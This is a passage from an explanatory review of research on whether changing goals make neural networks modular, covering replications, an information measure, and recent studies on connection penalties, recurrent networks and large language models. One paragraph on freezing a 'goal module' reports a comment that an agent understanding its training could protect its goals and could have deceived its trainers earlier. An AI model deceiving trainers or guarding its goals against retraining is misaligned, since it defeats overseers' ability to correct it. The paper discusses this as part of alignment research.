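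The team raised a more basic objection themselves after their replication of Kashtan and Alon's neural-network experiment mostly failed. Some non-modular network may need even fewer changes than the modular one to make a particular switch. For instance, changing a single weight might turn all the right answers for AND into the right answers for OR. Constant switching between the same two goals could select for such a network. The parameter argument is therefore more convincing for changes that are new to the network, so the team proposed randomly sampled goals (RMVG).

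### A measure based on information

The team used Q in their experiments but did not trust it. Q is defined for graphs, so applying it to a neural network requires choosing how to turn the weights into connection strengths. The team found several methods in the literature but no deep reason to prefer any of them. Q also counts strong connections that carry no information, such as two that always cancel each other out or ones that lead to a neuron that never activates. Wentworth had similar doubts. In the interview with AXRP, he called the usual graph measures "hacky" and predicted that a theorem about the wrong concept of modularity would need many assumptions and prove little.

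The team wanted to measure how much information parts of a network send each other. Mutual information, the obvious candidate, can be high even between parts that send each other nothing, because it measures how many bits two variables have in common. For example, a network might count the ducks in a picture and, separately, the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts rise and fall together, so their mutual information is high even if the two calculations exchange no information.

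Subtracting whatever information in both parts could have come from the input does not work either. Suppose the input A is a number, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result to A. C uses B's result, but A determines that result, so the subtraction leaves nothing. The same happens throughout any network whose input fully determines its activity.

The team's solution was to intervene. One runs the network normally and records how often B takes each value. Then one runs it again, sets B to values drawn with the same frequencies but without regard to the input, and records how C responds. The information that B sends to C is:

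I(B → C) = Σ P(b) × P(c | do(b)) × log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P(c) ]

Here P(b) and P(c) are the frequencies in the normal run, and "do(b)" means that the experimenter has set B to b. The sum is over all values of B and C. In the duck example, changing the duck count would not change the shadow count, so the correlation between them no longer counts as communication under this formula.

The team had no proof that this was the right formula and had tried it only on a thought experiment with coin tosses. The formula can miss connections through XOR, the main function in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. If C is B XOR D, and D is an independent coin toss, then C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever B is. The formula therefore gives zero bits, although changing B alone always changes C. Measuring B's effect on C and D together would reveal the connection, but this requires many more combinations of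 values, and the number grows quickly with the size of the groups.

The team suggested turning this formula into a modularity score by splitting the network into two groups in every possible way and measuring the information exchanged each time. The score would be the average amount exchanged divided by the lowest. It would need a correction for group size, because a group of only a few neurons sends little information anyway. Fifteen neurons can be split into two groups in 16,383 ways, and a hundred neurons in about 6 × 10²⁹, so in practice one would have to sample splits or search for good ones with a measure that is faster to compute. The team also came to doubt that modules are groups of neurons at all, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

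### What modules were for

Wentworth and his collaborators hoped the idea would first help with interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. People explain how to tell a cat from a dog in terms of face shape, whiskers and mouth. If a network had a module for each of these concepts, a researcher could understand it in the same terms instead of neuron by neuron.

A more ambitious idea was to use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train an agent to move around a small two-dimensional world. Its objective would keep changing, but the navigation skills it needed would stay the same. By the logic of MVG, whatever represents the objective should become a separate "goal module", perhaps with the help of a connection cost, and researchers could then inspect that module.

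The team also sketched how this could help to align a superintelligent system. Trainers would first train an agent while it was too weak to do harm or deceive them, and correct its goals by trial and error. They would then find the goal module, freeze its parameters, and train the rest of the agent until it became far more capable, with its goals intact. The team wrote that they highly doubted this would work, and offered it only to show why such research might matter.

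Their doubt was justified, because a frozen module still sends its signals to a network that keeps changing, and that network could learn to ignore them or use them differently. The team planned to shape the later training so that the agent always did better by using the frozen module, but they had no method for this. A commenter asked whether freezing was needed, since an agent with good goals might keep them during further training. Someone replied that only an agent that understood its own training could protect its goals in this way, and that such an agent could also have deceived its trainers earlier.

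### Modules in reinforcement learning

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested part of this hope. They trained agents in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach the correct key of two. In the other two, one two-dimensional and one three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The network that chose the agent's moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers gave each neuron a position and penalized connections more the stronger and longer they were. During training, they also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this lowered the penalty. They later removed the weakest connections and trained the network further without the penalty.

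The networks developed one module that used horizontal positions to choose between left and right, and a separate one that used vertical positions to choose between up and down. Soligo and colleagues developed a method to find these modules automatically, and confirmed what each module did by changing its weights and watching how the agent behaved. The agents succeeded somewhat less often as the penalty rose. In the obstacle worlds, a high penalty separated the modules completely, but the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions.

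A person can recognize these modules, whose structure matches their function, in networks that learned by gradient descent. This is a success for the interpretability hope, though in an easy case, because the network received positions as coordinates and each action moved the agent along one axis. But the modules came from a connection cost, not from MVG. No goal module appeared either. In the world with two keys, both navigation modules used the information about which key was the target, even at the highest penalties, so one could not hold the agent's goal constant by freezing a single part.

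Structurally separate modules do not always have separate functions, either. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the clusters in ordinary trained networks are highly entangled. When they trained networks to form clusters that interact less, the circuits inside became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialized in particular tasks.

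### Where the research went

Wentworth still wants to find human concepts inside neural networks. In 2023 and 2024 he worked mostly on natural latents, a mathematical account of the summaries he had in mind. A natural latent is a variable, such as the temperature of a gas, that one can estimate from any of several parts of a system. Once one knows its value, distant parts of the system are independent. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, he explains that such variables should translate reliably between the models that different minds use, but agrees that a given system need not contain one, since it could be a huge table of stored answers. He hopes to learn enough of an AI system's internal language to state a goal in it, and then direct the system's search at that goal. This plan doesn't require the goal to have its own module from the start.

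The step that MVG was supposed to explain remains unexplained. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth reports that his main focus moved in 2025 from natural latents to the problems they leave open. He describes one of these, how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment, as "wide open". One commenter on that post suggests that training can find a complicated solution only if it can learn it in small pieces that each lower the loss. The expected search time grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be in place before any of them helps, so a 1,000-part solution is much faster to find if it can be learned in pieces of at most 50 parts. If so, networks would learn in separate pieces, but the pieces might not stay separate, because a later piece may join two earlier ones.

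Bushnaq thought early on that connection costs play a significant part in modularity but don't explain all of it, and he went on to look for modules by other means. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) developed a method of searching for modules that uses the many ways a network's parameters can change without affecting what it does, which is close to Wentworth's idea of breadth. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting the parameters themselves into simple components, so that as few of them as possible are necessary for any one input. A component need not be a separate group of neurons, so this method can look for separate functions in a network whose wiring is not modular.

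Interpretability is still far from the readable modules that Wentworth and his collaborators hoped for. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how early optimism about mapping networks had given way to confusion by 2024 and 2025. In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split up the parameters of a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Goodfire, the company that published the work, wrote that researchers had made little progress in understanding how parameters carry out a network's computations.

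## Does the effect hold up in other neural networks?

McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery began their 2022 project by trying to reproduce the retina experiment, because the case for MVG in neural networks depended mostly on it. In their runs, the networks that evolved under the fixed goal were non-modular, as Kashtan and Alon had found, but so were the networks that evolved under MVG.

### The 2022 replication

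The team again evolved small networks with a genetic algorithm, using the same images and the same two goals. Their main change was to replace Kashtan and Alon's strategy for selecting parents with simpler ones, because they did not expect this choice to affect modularity. They tried several selection strategies, mutation rates and population sizes, and got non-modular networks each time. They argued that if MVG is a general effect, it should survive small changes like these.

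This argument weakens the claim that MVG works generally more than it weakens the original result. How an algorithm picks parents affects how strongly it rewards quick recovery after the goal switches. Clune and colleagues had already obtained modular networks from MVG on the same task with their own algorithm, though the networks were less modular when the goal changed too slowly. The 2022 team did not list the switching rate among the settings they varied. The effect seems to be real in some set-ups but to disappear easily when the set-up changes.

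The team wrote that the replication had "mostly" failed. They included "mostly" partly because they had changed the experiment and partly because they had not tried the logic circuits, where the original effect was larger. They planned a more exact repeat of the retina experiment and later asked other people to try the circuits. Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of either experiment with that code.

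The team had two possible explanations for the result. Repeatedly switching between the same two goals may have favored non-modular networks tuned to that particular switch, or the search may never reach modular solutions, however useful they would be.

One could tell these apart by measuring how quickly the networks recover after the goal switches. Tangled networks tuned to the switch should recover within a few generations. If the search has failed to find a modular design, recovery should be slow, as it was for Clune and colleagues' tangled networks.

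The team proposed a different test, randomly sampled modularly varying goals (RMVG). Each goal comes from a set so large that goals never or almost never repeat, but all of them share the same subgoals. A network can't become tuned to a switch that happens only once, so if tuning was the problem, RMVG should produce modular networks. The team also thought that training might fail with so many changes of goal.

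The retina task has too few goals for this, because there are only 16 ways to combine two yes-or-no subgoals, and only 10 of them depend on both. The team suggested a task with more possible goals, in which a network sees two handwritten digits, x and y, and must output ax + by. The numbers a and b change during training, and the network can learn about them only through its errors. The team does not appear to have published a result from this test.

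### A small test with handwritten digits

A reader of the team's proposal ran a version of it and posted the results in a comment. The reader joined pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained networks for 100 passes through the data. Some networks always had to output x + y. For the others, a and b were random whole numbers between −8 and 8, excluding zero, and they changed every 10 passes. For the last 10 passes, the reader set both to 1 so all the networks finished on the same goal.

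To measure modularity, the reader replaced one digit with another and recorded how much the network's activations changed, relative to their size. In a network with a separate part for each digit, many activations should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 for the fixed sum and 0.55 for the changing one, about a fifth lower, with about four runs of each. The average excludes one or two runs in which a network with changing goals failed to learn anything.

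This is weak evidence for MVG. There were few runs, and the reader was also not satisfied with the measure. The score cannot distinguish separated neurons from mixed ones. Suppose that in one network, one neuron outputs the digit x and another outputs the digit y. In a second network, the two neurons output (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, so each depends on both digits. If x changes from 3 to 7, the activations move by a distance of 4 in both networks, and their overall size is also the same in both. A network could also score lower just because it has more constant background activity.

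The goals have a similar weakness. Adjusting two output weights lets both networks produce any sum ax + by, so changing the sum gives the separated network no advantage in the last layer. A better test would use goals that are easy to reach from separate digits but hard to reach from mixtures of them.

### What makes trained networks modular?

Most recent experiments with gradient descent have varied something other than the sequence of goals. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built the modules in advance and tested whether each would take on its own function. Their network had two groups of 25 neurons, and each group received an image of one digit. Which digit the network had to report depended on whether the two had the same parity, so each group needed only one bit of information from the other.

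If a fraction p of the possible connections between the groups exists, the network's modularity is:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. A Q of 0.4 still leaves about 69 connections in each direction, far more than are needed to send one bit, so each group could learn about both digits. Specialization rose sharply only when very few connections remained. Three measures of specialization showed the same trend: how well another network could read each digit from a group, how much damage removing a group did, and how much a group's activity depended on each digit.

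The groups also failed to specialize when the two digits were often the same, because each digit could then be inferred from the other. When both groups received both images, they specialized only if each was too small to handle two digits. In this set-up, separate functions require both separable features in the environment and a shortage of neurons or connections. Kashtan and Alon's small retina networks met both conditions.

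Even a perfectly separable task does not always produce separate wiring. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different function of one input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, each connected to every neuron in the next layer. Ordinary training produced tangled wiring, as did training with random noise of constant strength in the neurons. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the wiring split into four clusters, one for each function.

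Qian and colleagues then obtained the same clusters without noise, by adding a penalty to the error:

penalty = Σ w² × |h|^α

Here h is a neuron's activity, w is the weight of one of its outgoing connections, and the sum is over all connections. The networks became modular with α equal to 1 or 2. With α equal to 0, the penalty is just the sum of the squared weights, which is very common in machine learning. A network can then mix its signals and separate them later without increasing the penalty, much as the mixed pair of neurons in the digit example did as well as the separated pair. When the penalty includes activity, mixing can increase it, but this also depends on the type of neuron. The clusters did not appear in a linear network with α equal to 2, and they were weaker when the neurons' output levelled off at high input.

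Finding the modules also took a lot of data. Qian and colleagues estimate that if learning one function takes m examples, a network needs on the order of D × m^D examples to find the modules in a task made up of D separate functions. If m is 10, that is about 40,000 examples for four functions and 500,000 for five. A network that already had the right modules would need only about 10, because it could learn all the functions at the same time. So modules would be hardest to find in tasks with many functions, which is also where they would save the most data.

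Other penalties can produce specialized parts. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five calculations at once. Given two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, a network had to output a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Some networks were also trained with a penalty on the absolute size of their weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The researchers switched off each weight in turn to see which calculations it affected.

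They scored specialization from 0 (the important weights matter equally to all five calculations) to 1 (each important weight matters to only one calculation). In the deepest hidden layer, the median score over 30 runs was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong penalty. The first layer changed much less and still served several calculations. A penalty on squared weights produced less specialization than one on absolute weights, consistent with Qian and colleagues' result.

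The parts could also work in new combinations. Shi and colleagues extracted the weights for addition and for multiplication, fed the result of the first into the second, and obtained a(a + b) without any retraining. Under the stronger penalties, this combination did at least as well as the whole network. MVG is supposed to reward such reuse, but here it appeared in networks whose goals had never changed. But the researchers had chosen the five calculations themselves and given each its own group of outputs, which may help explain why specialization was greatest near the output.

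None of these experiments tested MVG, and Béna and Goodman suggest varying environments as a possible extension of their work. The closest recent study is Yuhang Wu and colleagues' *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026). They trained recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, on one cognitive task, several tasks together, or several tasks introduced one after another. Networks trained on several tasks became more modular than those trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Introducing the tasks in sequence produced the most modular networks, and these also kept performing well after the researchers removed selected connections.

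An earlier version of the work, *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network* (Wu and Gu, 2024), also found that more tasks led to more modularity when network size was limited. Together with Béna and Goodman's results, this suggests that limited resources are important. It also fits poorly with Bushnaq's suggestion that networks become modular as they grow, though the networks in these studies are too small to show what happens at a much larger scale.

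The advantage of sequential training suggests that the order of tasks matters, as MVG would predict. But the comparison is between ways of introducing tasks, so it doesn't test whether the tasks need to share subgoals. Of the experiments on MVG, Kashtan and Alon's control with unrelated goals comes closest to testing that. Incremental learning also differs from MVG in that the network builds up a set of skills, whereas under MVG it has to satisfy only the current goal.

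### Large language models

Alignment researchers are most interested in much larger networks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks that involved language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain.

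For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the answer by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains.

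Han and colleagues confirmed that these neurons mattered by replacing the activity of one task's top neurons with their activity on the alternative problem, then testing the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average within the same domain and by 2.5 per cent in other domains. The separation was clearest for language, whose neurons hardly affected the other domains. It was weaker for social reasoning, where the corresponding falls were 7.9 and 2.0 per cent.

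This is good evidence for functional modularity in models that nobody designed to have these divisions. It does not show structural modularity, because the researchers compared which neurons the models use for each task and did not test whether those neurons connect more strongly to one another than to other neurons. The neurons for different domains often lie in the same layers.

The finding also does not identify a cause. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. But they studied finished models and did not change the training to test this. One could also see training on text as a kind of MVG, since different passages require different combinations of the same skills, and the 2022 team had wondered whether ordinary gradient descent might work this way.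 The finding would fit either account. Choosing between them would require training otherwise similar models on data that combine the skills in different ways.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other, although it can represent the meanings of words about people and objects. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks, not just on knowing the words.

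Some overlap between tasks may nevertheless exist before a model learns anything. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) applied the same method to a model with 410 million parameters from the start of training. Two closely related grammar tasks already shared 15 per cent of their top neurons when the weights were random, about 3.6 times the paper's baseline. The overlap jumped to more than 50 per cent as the model learned grammar. These figures can't be compared directly with Han and colleagues', which use a smaller share of neurons and a different formula. Physical reasoning, which the model was not yet learning, showed almost no grouping. Similar inputs and the network's design can account for part of an overlap, while learning seems to add much more.

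### Different measures, different verdicts

Whether a network counts as modular can depend on the measure used. Daniel Filan co-wrote studies that reported modularity in modern trained networks, but when he and his colleagues repeated the experiments with a second measure, they found no more modularity than expected by chance. The 2022 team found that two measures could also give opposite results on whether a small network was modular. One measure was based on the size of the weights and the other on how strongly neurons respond to each other.

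Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) show in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that the unit of analysis also matters. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for parts that served one task but not another. They compared a task that required responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that required reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored how far removing one part damaged only the first task and removing another damaged only the second.

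The researchers first looked for separate groups of neurons. They then let each part be a subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity that can involve every neuron. In the digit example, the neurons representing x + y and x − y each mix x and y, but x and y are still separate directions in their joint activity. A rotation keeps the directions at right angles, while a general linear transformation may not.

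| How the parts were defined | Softplus neurons | Tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh networks differ in the function that turns a neuron's input into its output. Softplus outputs can grow without limit, while tanh outputs level off in both directions. The tanh networks show no modularity at the level of single neurons, but their subspaces are clearly separated. Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern in vision models for the content of a picture and its artistic style. When the parts of one model were groups of neurons, an image's nearest neighbours in the style part shared its style only 1.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content part. When the parts came from a general linear transformation, the ratio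 was 16. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who found neurons specialized for language as a whole and put grammar and word meaning in the same domain.

Subspaces are easier to find than separate neurons partly because the method has more freedom to look for them. Saha and colleagues guarded against this by testing on new data and, for the recurrent networks, by removing each subspace and checking what the network could still do. For the vision and language models, they tested which images or sentences lay close together, which is weaker evidence that the model computes the two functions separately. The method also needs a researcher to name the two functions in advance, such as grammar and meaning, so it would not reveal a module for something nobody had thought to look for.
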